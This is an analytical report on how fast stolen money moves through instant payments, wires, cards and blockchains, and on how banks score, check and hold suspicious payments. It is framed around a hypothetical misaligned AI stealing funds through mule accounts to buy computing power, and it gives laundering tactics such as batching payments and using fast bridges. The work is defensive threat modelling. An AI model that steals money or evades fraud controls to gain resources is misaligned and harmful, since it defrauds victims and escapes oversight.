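The time limit has also changed how banks check for sanctions. They used to check both parties to each transfer against the lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen. Most matches were false, but nobody could review them within the time limit, so the banks rejected the payments. The regulation now requires banks to check their customers against these lists at least once a day, and to stop screening individual instant payments for this purpose.

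The banks also have to settle with each other. In Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, the larger institutions keep accounts at the central bank, which settles each payment by moving money between them. After that the payment is irrevocable, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual 2025*. These accounts can't go below zero, and banks top them up mainly during the working day, with extra on Fridays to last the weekend. A thief who tried to move an enormous sum on a Sunday could therefore be limited by the bank's own balance, though $40,000 would be far too small for this to matter.

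The student's bank can still return an irrevocable payment, but the return is a new payment in the opposite direction, so it works only if the money is still in the account.

### Batches, wires and cards

Older bank transfers leave more time to reconsider a payment because banks collect them into batches and submit them at set times. In the Netherlands, ordinary transfers go through only on business days and reach the recipient in the morning, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *Continued growth of instant payments*. Crowdfund Insider's *EU* quotes an official description of ordinary euro transfers as arriving by the next business day, which can mean three calendar days.

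If the thief had sent the $40,000 in a batch on a Friday evening, the company might have had until Monday to notice the theft. Its bank could have removed the payment before submitting the batch. After a batch settles, the bank usually has to ask the receiving bank to return the money, much as it would after an instant payment.

A wire is a bank transfer that settles individually, often for a large sum. Most domestic wires in the United States go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. The sender's bank can cancel a wire it has not yet sent, but the payment is final once the Federal Reserve has credited the receiving bank. A wire is therefore no easier to reverse than an instant payment. The main difference for a thief is that Fedwire, unlike FedNow, closes on weekends. An international wire may also pass through several banks, any of which could stop it.

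The cardholder's bank approves a card payment within seconds, but the shop then waits one to three working days for its money, according to Paytia's *What is the Faster Payments Service?*. The cardholder can typically dispute the payment for about 120 days. If the dispute succeeds, the card network takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback.

A chargeback returns the cardholder's money but does not undo the purchase. If somebody rents servers for a week with a stolen card, the hosting company may lose the payment two months later, but that person has already used the servers. Although card payments are the easiest of these to reverse, they may still be quite useful to an AI trying to obtain a service rather than money.

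### Speeds, limits and reach

The limit on a single instant payment has grown quickly. RTP, a private American network that competes with FedNow, started in 2017 with a limit of $25,000 and raised it to $10 million in February 2025, according to U.S. Bank. Moving $10 million would have taken 400 payments under the first limit. Digital Transactions' *BNY Sends the Largest Payment So Far Over the 8-Year-Old RTP Network* (2025) reported that the bank BNY moved that amount in one payment the day after the latest increase.

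FedNow raised its transfer limit from $1 million to $10 million in November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). A month earlier, SEPA Instant, the scheme for instant euro transfers across Europe, removed its €100,000 limit, according to slides from the European Payments Council. The council, which writes the scheme's rules, gives membership figures in *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). Pay.UK, which operates Britain's Faster Payments system, describes it in *Types of Faster Payment transactions*.

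| System | Time to reach the recipient | Limit per payment | Reach | Source for reach or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNow (US) | Seconds | $10 million | Over 1,500 institutions at the end of 2025 | Federal Reserve Financial Services |
| RTP (US) | Seconds | $10 million | Over 1,100 institutions in February 2026 | ABA Banking Journal |
| Faster Payments (UK) | Usually almost immediate | £1 million | UK banks and building societies | Pay.UK |
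| SEPA Instant (Europe) | Ten seconds at most | None across the scheme | 2,817 providers in April 2026 | European Payments Council |
| Pix (Brazil) | Target of under 4.6 seconds for 99% of payments, excluding time in the banks' own systems | Varies; the largest payment so far was R$3.5 billion | 907 institutions at the end of 2025 | Banco Central do Brasil |

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) also works within seconds, but it limits most payments to ₹100,000, a little over $1,000. A thief would need more than 30 such payments to move $40,000. Monitoring software could recognise the pattern of that many payments leaving one account in an afternoon.

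The number of members in a payment network can overstate how far money can travel through it. When FedNow had about 1,400 institutions, most could only receive instant payments, not send them, according to PaymentsJournal. A mule account at a receive-only bank could take in stolen money within seconds, but the mule would have to pass it on some other way. The Clearing House, which operates RTP, says that RTP carries over 98% of instant payments between American banks (*RTP® Network Marks May Day with Record-Breaking Volume and Value*, 2026).

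Instant payments are becoming the ordinary way to send money in Europe, so a payment is no longer suspicious just because it is instant. Their share of euro credit transfers rose from 19.7% in the third quarter of 2024 to 30.7% a year later, according to the European Payments Council's *Status Update on SCT Inst Scheme, QR-Code Standardisation and VOP Scheme* (2025). It reached 35.6% in early 2026. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments since 9 October 2025.

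A large Pix payment may still stand out. In December 2025, half of the Pix payments between institutions were below R$36, and 99% were below R$3,900. A payment of $40,000 would have been more than 50 times R$3,900 at the exchange rate of the time.

### How a blockchain payment becomes final

A cryptocurrency payment has no receiving bank to accept or reject it. The sender signs a transaction with a secret key and broadcasts it to the network. One of the computers that maintain the ledger puts the transaction in a block, a bundle of transactions that the others then add to their copies. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before, so to remove an old payment, an attacker would have to rebuild its block and every later one, then get the rest of the network to accept the new version.

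Bitcoin's computers compete to produce blocks by guessing solutions to a puzzle, and they find one about every ten minutes on average. Because the guessing is random, roughly one wait in seven lasts longer than 20 minutes. A payment's reversal becomes less likely with each new block but is never formally ruled out. Each block adds to the work an attacker would have to redo while everyone else keeps extending the original chain.

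In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated how likely an attacker is to replace a payment. An attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance if the recipient waits for one block, but only about 0.02% if the recipient waits for six. Six blocks take about an hour, and many recipients of large payments have treated that as safe enough. But an attacker with 30% of the computing power still has about an 18% chance after five blocks.

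Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, has a defined point at which payments become final. It adds a block of payments every 12 seconds. The participants who maintain the ledger deposit ether, the network's currency, and vote on which blocks to accept. A block becomes final after two rounds of voting in which participants holding at least two-thirds of the deposits agree, usually about 15 minutes after the payment. To reverse it, participants with at least a third of the deposits would have to break the rules, and they would lose their deposits.

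Tron, a network people often use to send the dollar stablecoin Tether, is faster because it relies on far fewer participants. It produces a block about every three seconds and has only 27 elected block producers at a time. A payment becomes final once 19 of them have built on its block, which takes about a minute.

These waits protect the recipient, so a thief doesn't always have to observe them. When he moves money between his own wallets, he is also the recipient, and he can usually send it onward as soon as it appears in a block. He has to wait when he pays someone else, such as an exchange that won't credit a bitcoin deposit until several blocks have passed. The period before finality hardly helps the victim, because reversing the payment would require overpowering the network.

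Finality on a blockchain also doesn't stop a stablecoin issuer from freezing the wallet later.

### Bridges between networks

Bitcoin can't move on Ethereum's ledger, and a Tether token on Tron exists only there. A bridge is a service that moves value between networks. In one common design, the user sends tokens to the bridge, which locks them on the first network and issues the same number of substitute tokens on the second. When someone returns the substitutes, the bridge destroys them and releases the originals.

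If the bridge issues the substitutes before the original deposit is final, the deposit could disappear and leave them unbacked. A cautious bridge from Ethereum therefore waits about 15 minutes for finality. Other bridges keep their own supply of tokens on both networks and pay the user within seconds or minutes, for a fee that covers the risk.

Some routes are much slower. Many networks built on top of Ethereum to make payments cheaper have an official bridge that holds withdrawals for about seven days so that anyone can challenge a false one. A thief can avoid this wait by using a faster bridge, if it has enough tokens to cover the withdrawal. For a large sum, the thief may have to split the money into smaller transfers or use the official bridge.

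### What stays slow

In the student's case, the stolen money moves through two bank transfers before anyone withdraws cash or buys cryptocurrency. Even at ten seconds each, the transfers take 20 seconds, so a payment system ten times as fast would save only 18 seconds of the hour.

A thief in control of a company's account could save more time by submitting payments together, paying a hundred mules almost as quickly as one. Under the EU regulation, a bank that lets a business submit ordinary transfers in a package must let it do the same with instant ones. The bank must start splitting the package into individual payments immediately and send each one as soon as it is ready.

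Whoever moves the stolen money must first have a hundred mule accounts. Each requires either a person whose identity the bank has checked or false documents good enough to pass that check. Opening an account online may take minutes, but recruiting willing account holders at that scale probably takes weeks. All of this can happen before the theft, so it lengthens the operation without giving anyone more time to stop the money. Banks do have a chance to notice the accounts before they receive anything.

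Individual banks can slow transfers by setting limits. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services, FedNow lets a bank cap the total a customer sends over a period and set a lower cap for new account holders. A newly opened mule account might receive $10,000 and be unable to send it all on the same day. Limits that customers set for themselves give weaker protection. The EU regulation lets customers change theirs at any time before a payment, so a thief with full access to the account could presumably raise the limit first.

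Banks can add delays too. Stripe's *How Faster Payments in the UK works* describes British banks that hold suspicious payments or delay the first payment to a new recipient, and smaller banks that credit incoming payments only overnight. Starling Bank's *What is Faster Payments and how does it work?* says longer waits of between two and 24 hours are uncommon.

Instant payments also tend not to work across borders. The European scheme for instant transfers with one end outside the euro payments area had only 95 providers in April 2026, compared with 2,817 for SEPA Instant. A proposal would require some SEPA Instant members to join it. Until then, money leaving Europe will often have to go by international wire or as cryptocurrency, which moves as easily between countries as within them.

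Turning the money into cash is slower still. Cash machines have daily limits, so a mule with $10,000 to withdraw may have to go to a bank counter during opening hours and answer an employee's questions. Someone converting cryptocurrency to cash usually needs a bank account to receive the proceeds and an exchange that has checked their identity.

An AI that wants computing power may not need cash, and how soon it gets that power depends on what it buys. Rented servers can be running within minutes of the payment. Purchased processors may still be in a warehouse days after the payment becomes final, and a seller who learns of the theft before shipping them can refuse to send them.

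## How long stolen money stays within reach

Thieves who steal cryptocurrency usually start moving it within hours, and sometimes within seconds, but they often need days or weeks to move it where nobody can follow it. Banks may have far less time. A senior banker in India put their realistic window for catching a fraudulent payment at "30 seconds to 1 minute", according to Financial Express (2026). The evidence on cryptocurrency is much better because a public ledger shows the time of each transfer, while only the banks involved can see how quickly a mule account empties.

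### Timing 255 cryptocurrency thefts

The *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) by Global Ledger, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, covers 255 hacks from 2025, in which victims lost $4.04 billion. The company followed the stolen money on the blockchain and recorded when the theft happened, when the money first left the thief's wallet and when the public learned of the hack. It also recorded the first and last deposits at an exchange or mixer. A mixer pools many users' cryptocurrency and pays it out to new wallets, so that outsiders can't match withdrawals with deposits.

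Thieves took about 17 hours on average to move the money on, and two seconds in the fastest case. In about 76% of the hacks, money moved before the public learned of the theft, although some victims presumably knew before they said so. The first deposit at an exchange or mixer came after 5.2 days on average, and the last after 9.3 days.

None of these is exactly the time to exit. The first movement only puts the money in another wallet, where everyone can still see it. The last deposit is closer, but Global Ledger stops there because further tracing is often unreliable, and the money may still be within reach. An exchange controls its customers' deposits and may know who the customers are, so stolen money can be easier to freeze there than before it arrived. The 9.3 days may therefore be too short an estimate for thefts that end at an exchange, and too long for those where the thief spends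 the cryptocurrency directly.

The company sells the monitoring that its report recommends, so it has a reason to stress how fast thieves are. Its tracing tool is proprietary, which makes the times hard for outsiders to check. The report may also leave out hacks that victims never disclosed.

### What the averages hide

An average of 17 hours is a poor guide to how long most victims had. In the second half of 2025, the average was nearly 19 hours, but the money moved within 15 minutes in 58% of cases. The other 42% must have taken about 45 hours on average, and possibly no theft took close to 19 hours.

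The average time to the last deposit has a similar problem. Global Ledger reports the shares of hacks that finished within a day, a week and 29 days, which the table lists separately.

| Time from theft to last deposit | Share of the 255 hacks |
|---|---|
| Up to a day | 28.2% |
| A day to a week | 13.3% |
| A week to 29 days | 8.9% |
| More than a month | 5.8% |
| No time given | 43.8% |

The thieves in the last group had probably not finished, since almost half of all the stolen money was still unspent when Global Ledger did its research. An unfinished theft has no finishing time to include, so the 9.3-day average presumably covers only the other 56% of hacks. About half of those finished within a day, but a minority of slow cases pulled the average up.

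Leaving out unfinished cases also makes the average too low. Global Ledger analysed each half-year using only the activity visible in that period, so a hack on 20 December would have counted as finished only if the thief was done by 31 December, 11 days later. Analysing the same hacks again now would almost certainly give a higher average.

The share of hacks that finish within a given time is more useful for planning a response than the average time. If an exchange needs a day to act on a warning, it will be too late for at least 28% of hacks, even though hacks take 9.3 days on average to finish. That percentage counts every hack equally, although one theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounted for over 36% of the money lost in 2025. The fastest complete case took 2 minutes and 57 seconds, but the thief moved everything in a single step. In the second half of the year, the fastest thief handled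 5.6 times as much money and took 8 minutes and 34 seconds.

### Earlier disclosure in 2026

*Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, by Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) of Global Ledger, covers 224 hacks from the first half of 2026. Victims publicly disclosed the thefts after 17.7 hours on average, down from 37.2 hours a year earlier. The first deposit at an exchange or mixer came 75.5 hours after disclosure, up from 50.8, which gave exchanges and investigators about a day longer to prepare for the money's arrival.

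Sypalo and Syrotin offer a plausible explanation, that early publicity may make thieves more cautious. This effect looks less important when the two intervals are added together. Assuming both averages cover the same hacks, thieves took about 88 hours from theft to first deposit in early 2025 and 93 hours in early 2026. Only about five hours of the extra day came from slower thieves, and the rest came from victims disclosing thefts earlier.

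The comparison also omits the second half of 2025, when thieves took about 1.8 times as long to reach the first deposit as in the first half. That would be roughly 158 hours, so thieves seem to have sped up again in 2026. Earlier disclosure still helps, because an exchange can block stolen money only if somebody has told it which wallets to watch.

### Thefts that pass through mixers

*How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found longer delays. It traced the proceeds of 27 thefts from 2020 to 2025, all of which passed through Tornado Cash or Railgun, the two main mixers on Ethereum. The stolen money took a median of 10.5 days to reach the mixer and, after leaving it, a median of 6.7 days to reach an identifiable service, such as an exchange. For other people using the same mixers on the same days, the medians were 2.8 hours and 2 hours.

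Adding the two medians, 10.5 and 6.7, would not give the total time, because medians don't sum and neither figure includes the time inside the mixer. That time appears to be short, since about 85% of the gaps between neighbouring deposits and withdrawals within each case were under a day. However, the mixer hides whether the money coming out was the same money that went in.

The 10.5 days are about twice Global Ledger's 5.2-day average for the first deposit. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Fu and colleagues included a theft only if public investigators had documented its use of a mixer and both a deposit and a withdrawal could be verified on the ledger. This leaves out thieves who went straight to an exchange, and probably many small, quick thefts that nobody investigated. In 21 of their 27 cases, the thief had obtained a wallet's secret key, compared with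 only 13% of Global Ledger's hacks, most of which exploited software faults.

Global Ledger also counts each hack once, timing only its first deposit, while the mixer study appears to count every deposit, including those made weeks after the first. Two 2022 thefts, from the Ronin and Harmony bridges, supplied 49% of the mixer study's deposits, so its median may largely reflect how those thieves behaved.

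The mixer study also gives the length of each case from beginning to end, with a median of 290 days. These lengths presumably include some transfers from before the theft, since the figure for a 2024 theft from the exchange WazirX is 1,081 days, which is longer than the time between the start of 2024 and the study's release in September 2026.

Laundering money through a mixer can be quick. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023) covers 33 thefts and frauds from 2018 to 2022, in which the laundering took between one day and more than two years. In 2022, the thief who robbed the exchange LCX swapped the stolen tokens for ether and sent it all to the mixer Tornado Cash in about a day.

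### The Bybit theft, day by day

The February 2025 theft from Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, had a fast phase and a slow one.

- 19 February: Hackers broke into the systems of Safe Wallet, the service Bybit used to approve large transfers, and altered its code, according to *RiskTagger* (2025), which proposes an AI tool for tracing laundered cryptocurrency.
- 21 February, 14:15 UTC: The hackers tested their access by moving 90 dollars' worth of Tether. It was Friday evening in the United Arab Emirates, and the tracing company Crystal Intelligence believes they chose the hour because few staff would be working.
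- 21 February, 14:16 UTC: The hackers emptied the wallet of about $1.46 billion, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.
- Later on 21 February: The hackers spread the money over more than 40 wallets and swapped the other stolen tokens for ether, according to data from the analysis firm Nansen in FXStreet (2025).
- 26 February: The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) named the culprit. The hackers had already converted some of the money to bitcoin and other currencies and scattered it across thousands of addresses.
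- 1 to 3 March: Swaps from ether to bitcoin surged, according to *LOCARD* (2026), a study of transfers between blockchains.
- 4 March: Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, announced that the hackers had converted 83% of the stolen ether to bitcoin. He classed 77% of the money as traceable, 20% as "gone dark" and 3% as frozen, as ForkLog (2025) reported.
- 21 April: Zhou's figures were now 68.6% traceable, 27.6% gone dark and 3.8% frozen, according to a later report by ForkLog (2025).

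Bybit (2025) said in a statement on the day of the theft that it detected the activity at about 12:30 UTC. That time is probably a mistake, because it is more than an hour and a half before the theft appears on the ledger.

In the first 11 days, about 1.8% of the stolen money became untraceable each day. Over the next 48 days, the rate fell to about 0.16% a day. *FLOWSHIELD* (Fu, Deppeler and colleagues, 2026) treats the first two weeks as the period of intense laundering and counts about 231,000 laundering transactions on Ethereum and Bitcoin in that time, an average of one every five seconds. By Zhou's account, though, most of this activity did not hide the money.

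By Zhou's figures, more than two-thirds of the money was still traceable on 21 April, 59 days after the theft. The student's bank in the earlier example could lawfully have filed its report after 58 days, and a report that slow could still have helped investigators follow the Bybit money. But Zhou had an interest in reassuring his customers, and his figures are not an independent audit.

Investigators can also trace some money that no one can freeze. Bitcoin has no issuer that can block a wallet, so investigators may watch stolen bitcoin for months without being able to freeze it. If the hackers later send it to an exchange, the exchange can freeze it, even long after the theft.

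### Why a fast thief may cash out slowly

Moving cryptocurrency to another wallet costs a small fee and requires nobody's permission, and moving it quickly protects the thief. The Bybit hackers probably swapped the other stolen tokens for ether on the first day because the companies that issued those tokens might have been able to block them.

Cashing out is harder because somebody has to accept the money. Once a hack is public, tracing companies label the thief's wallets and exchanges can refuse deposits from them. Global Ledger believes that many thieves wait for this attention to fade, and it cites the $1.97 billion still unspent from the hacks of 2025. Some surely do, but others may have failed to find a buyer or lost the key to the wallet, and the blockchain looks the same in every case.

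Large sums take longer for practical reasons too. Tornado Cash accepts only fixed amounts, so the Ronin thieves made 1,751 deposits to put $449 million through it. Software could submit that many deposits quickly, but a mixer hides money among other people's, so a thief who wants to stay hidden has to wait for other users' deposits. A thief who sent everything in one afternoon could easily account for most of the traffic, and investigators would then have a good idea whose money was coming out.

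Experienced thieves don't seem to be in a particular hurry. In the hacks from late 2025 that Global Ledger links to North Korea, the stolen money first moved after 54 minutes on average, with delays ranging from about 14 minutes to 2 hours and 22 minutes. The company takes this as a sign that the hackers were planning what to do with the money, although it examined only six such hacks and not all of the links to North Korea are confirmed. Yev Broshevan, who runs the security firm Hacken, says in the same report that some North Korean groups take their money out of Tornado Cash within a day or two, while others wait for weeks or months.

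The delay is therefore partly a choice. A thief who needed $50,000 immediately could probably cash out that much and leave the rest for later, and the date of the last deposit would not show when the $50,000 became available.

### How soon mules empty their accounts

The Indian estimate comes from Ranjan Bhattacharya, a managing director at HSBC, whom Financial Express quoted from a panel on mule accounts at the Global Fintech Fest in September 2026. Indian banks have traditionally counted on a "golden window" of around 15 minutes to spot a fraudulent payment and try to recover the money. Bhattacharya considered this too long now that instant payments are common. He preferred a window of 30 to 60 seconds, but said two minutes might be a more realistic upper limit.

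This is an experienced banker's judgement of how fast banks have to act, not a measurement of how long money stays in mule accounts. That speed is at least physically possible. A mule holding $10,000 would need about ten UPI payments at the usual limit to empty the account. Software could send them within a minute if the bank allowed it. A student typing the payments into a phone would take longer, and one who had to find a cash machine would take longer still.

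Stolen money can also remain in the banking system after it leaves the first account. In the example of the stolen $40,000, the student's account might be empty within a minute, but the cash withdrawals come most of an hour after the theft. The other four banks therefore have longer to act than the student's bank, provided somebody tells them which payments to look for.

A bank could measure how long stolen money stays in an account from its own records, which show when each payment arrived and when the money left. But it would have to know which incoming payments were stolen, and it often learns this only when a victim complains. Thefts that nobody noticed would be missing from the results.

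The average would be as misleading for mule accounts as it is for cryptocurrency. Suppose 95 out of 100 mule accounts were empty after two minutes, and the other five sat untouched for two days because the mules were slow or had lost their nerve. The average would be almost two and a half hours, but a bank that planned to respond within two hours would be too late for 95 of the 100.

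## Checking and delaying payments before they settle

A mule may be able to empty an account within a minute, so the safest time to stop a stolen payment is before the victim's bank sends it. British banks seem to do this fairly often. In 2025 they stopped 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take through unauthorised fraud, according to *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses figures from members of the trade association UK Finance. Unauthorised fraud is when somebody other than the customer makes the payment, for example by taking over a company's online banking. UK Finance doesn't give a figure for how much authorised fraud was prevented, where the thief tricks the customer into making the payment. Losses from authorised fraud rose by 19%.

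### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer presses "send", the bank's software gathers the available data on the payment and calculates how likely it is to be fraudulent. This usually takes a fraction of a second, well within the ten seconds that EU law allows for an instant payment.

The software checks whether the customer has used this phone or computer before, and whether they have ever paid this recipient. It compares the amount with the account's balance and history. It may also look at how the person types or moves the mouse. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection products, argue in a foreword to the UK Finance report that this behaviour can reveal a thief who has the right password.

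One common kind of model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the recipient is new and whether the payment would take more than half the balance, and raises or lowers the score based on the results. Training on past payments that the bank knows were legitimate or fraudulent determines which tests the trees use and how much each result counts.

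The bank then sets thresholds for acting on the score. Suppose it releases payments that score below 50 out of 100, shows a warning for those from 50 to 80, holds those from 80 to 95 for an employee to check, and refuses any that score higher. The $40,000 payment to the student comes from an unfamiliar computer and goes to a new recipient, so it might score 90 and wait for an employee. But if the company often pays new contractors similar sums, the same payment might score only 60. The bank would then show only a warning, which the thief would click past.

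UK Finance notes that fraudulent payments from business accounts are harder to spot because businesses regularly make large, genuine payments. Businesses suffered 68% of the losses from scams involving false invoices or changed payment details in 2025.

A bank can also ask for more proof, such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. Criminals now trick customers into revealing these codes, but UK Finance still credits the codes with reducing losses, because the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

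### Checking the recipient's name

For a name check, the customer's bank sends the recipient's bank the name and account number the customer typed. The recipient's bank compares the name with its records and replies that it matches, nearly matches or does not match. The comparison has to allow for nicknames, initials and a missing "Ltd". If it is too strict, customers see so many needless warnings that they stop reading them, and if it is too lenient, a thief can use an account in a similar name.

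The check works best when the victim means to pay someone genuine. A home buyer might receive an email that appears to come from their solicitor but gives a criminal's account number. The name on that account probably won't match the solicitor's, so the buyer gets a warning. British losses from scams like this, in which a criminal diverts a payment or poses as somebody else, came to about £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter of authorised fraud losses, down from over half in 2020.

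Name checks may have contributed to this fall, but so may the other warnings and publicity campaigns that UK Finance mentions, and criminals may have changed their methods. Name checks don't stop scams in which the victim pays the person they intended to pay, such as a fake investment adviser, because the name is correct. Losses from these scams rose by 35% to £437 million.

### Why most alerts are false

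Fraud is so rare that most alerts from even a good model will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are fraudulent. A model that catches 80% of the fraudulent payments raises 800 correct alerts. If it also flags 0.5% of honest payments, it adds about 50,000 false alerts, so only about 1.6% of its alerts are correct.

The bank can raise the threshold so the model flags only the riskiest payments, or lower it to catch more fraud. The rates in the first and last rows below are also assumptions.

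| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95%, flags 3% of honest payments) | 950 | 50 | About 300,000 | 0.3% |
| Middle (catches 80%, flags 0.5%) | 800 | 200 | About 50,000 | 1.6% |
| High (catches 50%, flags 0.05%) | 500 | 500 | About 5,000 | 9% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one avoids about 45,000 false alerts on honest payments but lets through 300 more frauds. British customers lost an average of about £2,800 per case of unauthorised remote banking fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance. At that rate, the 300 frauds would cost about £830,000, or £18 for each false alert avoided. A bank should therefore raise the threshold only if a false alert costs it and the customer more than £18 in staff time and inconvenience.

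Staff time alone could come close to that. If an employee needs ten minutes for each alert, the middle threshold creates about 8,500 hours of work, or a day's work for more than 1,000 people. The high threshold creates a day's work for about 115 people. A bank might therefore have employees check only the highest scores and rely on automatic warnings for the rest.

Changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. To make fewer of both, the bank needs better information.

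### Looking across the whole payment network

The operator of a payment system can see payments between all its member banks, while each bank sees mainly its own customers. *Project Hertha*, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether the operator's view could help banks find criminal accounts.

There was no suitable real payment data with the criminal payments labelled, so the project team generated artificial data. It used AI models and anonymised bank records to simulate a year of payments in Britain, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. It then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten kinds, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were criminal.

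The detection software learned from the first nine months of data and then searched the last three. It had past examples of only seven of the ten kinds of scheme, so that the team could see how well it found unfamiliar ones. Each bank had full data on its own customers, but the operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with codes in place of names.

In the joint version, the operator gave banks a risk score for each account, and the banks' models learned when to rely on it. Every version flagged the same number of accounts, so a version that found more criminals also raised fewer false alarms.

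| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks with the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Unfamiliar schemes | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator's scores therefore helped banks find about 12% more criminal accounts, a modest gain. For unfamiliar schemes, the gain was 26%. Unfamiliar schemes are the closer comparison for a misaligned AI, since banks have few if any confirmed examples of one laundering money. But people designed those schemes too, and an AI's methods might differ more from the training data.

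The scores helped most with schemes that spread money across many accounts at different banks, as when the student pays four other mules. They helped less when a scheme used few accounts or mixed bank transfers with cash, which the operator cannot see.

Hertha flagged accounts, so it did not measure how often a bank could stop a particular payment. If the student's account already had a high score when the $40,000 arrived, the bank could check the money before letting the student spend it. A mule account opened that week would have little history to score.

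Judging accounts instead of transactions makes the base rate less of a problem, because 1 in 100 simulated accounts was criminal, compared with 1 in 2,500 transactions. If the proportion of criminal accounts was the same in the final three months, about half the joint version's alerts were right. When the operator flagged only the riskiest 0.2% of accounts, 95% of its alerts were right, but on the same assumption it would have found only about a fifth of the criminal accounts. Finding 51% of them meant that 73% of its alerts were false.

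Real results would probably be worse, because the simulated criminals follow patterns that experts described and don't change their behaviour when a bank catches them. The simulation also left out business accounts, so it gives little guidance on the company's payment to the student. An earlier BIS project, Aurora, reported that pooling data made detection three times as accurate, but its baseline was banks applying fixed rules in isolation. The banks in Hertha already had good models, which left less room for improvement.

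Training software on confirmed past cases improved detection much more than the operator's scores did. Using the operator's data, software trained on these cases found 39% of the criminal accounts, while software that looked only for unusual behaviour found 6%. The BIS Innovation Hub suggests that past suspicious activity reports could supply some of the cases. Even a SAR that arrives 58 days after a theft could help software recognise later thefts that use the same method.

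Banks can also use federated learning to train a shared model without showing each other their customers' data. The model trains at each bank, and only the resulting updates to the model leave the bank. Swift (2025), the company that carries payment messages between banks worldwide, tested this with 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions. It reported that the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

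The announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so the shared model may have caught more fraud partly by flagging more payments. The results also cover only known types of fraud. Swift planned a second round of tests with real transactions. It hopes that sharing intelligence will let banks stop fraud in minutes. A response time of minutes would be useful for an international transfer that passes through several banks, but too slow for most instant payments.

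### Holding a payment while someone checks

Software can score a payment almost immediately, but an employee needs more time to phone the customer. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a British bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer.

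The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after it receives the order. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank. If a customer orders a payment on Friday 6 March 2026, the bank has until the end of Monday to find grounds for suspicion and tell the customer about the delay. It can then hold the payment until the end of Thursday 12 March, almost a week after the order. But the bank can delay an instant payment only if the software flags it before the bank sends it.

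The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, explains how banks should use this power in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). It warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and that grounds for suspicion must be more than speculation. Once a bank establishes that it should make the payment, it must do so immediately rather than wait for the deadline.

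The power covers only payments the customer has authorised, in sterling and within the UK. It would not apply to the $40,000, which the company never authorised, though a bank that realised this would presumably refuse the payment anyway. It also doesn't apply to the student's payments to the other mules if the student is part of the fraud, because someone other than the payer must have carried out the deception. In that case, the student's bank would have to rely on money-laundering law and could ask the National Crime Agency for consent before paying.

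The student's bank can also hold money as it arrives. Normally it must let the customer use an incoming payment immediately. But the FCA considers that a bank is not liable for a delay if releasing the money would break money-laundering or terrorist-financing law, or if the bank cannot yet tell whether it would, for reasons outside its control. For example, the bank might be waiting for information from the sender's bank. For a theft like the one in the example, holding incoming money is probably the most useful power to delay payments, as long as the student's bank becomes suspicious before the student moves the money.

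Singapore lets the police intervene when a victim refuses to believe a warning. Under its Protection from Scams Act 2025, officers who reasonably believe that a customer is about to pay a scammer can issue a restriction order, which requires banks to limit the customer's transfers for up to 30 days. This gives relatives and police much longer to persuade the victim than the British hold does, but somebody must notice the scam first.

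A cooling-off period makes every customer wait, perhaps for 12 or 24 hours, after a risky change such as adding a new recipient, registering a new phone or raising a payment limit. The bank does not have to recognise the fraud, so a thief gains no advantage from using an unfamiliar method. But honest customers have to wait too, and a patient thief can add the mule account a day early. The wait therefore helps only if the bank tells the customer about the change through a channel the thief does not control.

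National figures do not clearly show the effect of Britain's longer hold. Losses from authorised fraud rose in 2025, the first full year of the new power, but they might have risen further without it. The FCA planned to collect information from firms and then consult on a permanent system for monitoring delays.

### What British banks stopped and lost in 2025

The industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Total fraud losses were £1.28 billion. Most of the prevented fraud involved payment cards, so the £1.68 billion figure is weak evidence about bank transfers.

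| Type of fraud | Prevented | Lost | Share stopped, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,333 million | £595 million | 69% |
| Online, mobile and telephone banking | £240 million | £104 million | 70% |
| Cheques | £107 million | £4 million | 96% |
| Authorised fraud | No figure | £576 million | No figure |

The second row covers thefts like the one from the company. Thieves tried to steal less money than in 2024, so losses fell by £39 million even though banks prevented £25 million less. If banks had stopped the same share of that money as in 2024, losses would still have fallen by about £23 million. The other £16 million or so of the fall came from banks raising the share they stopped from 65% to 70%.

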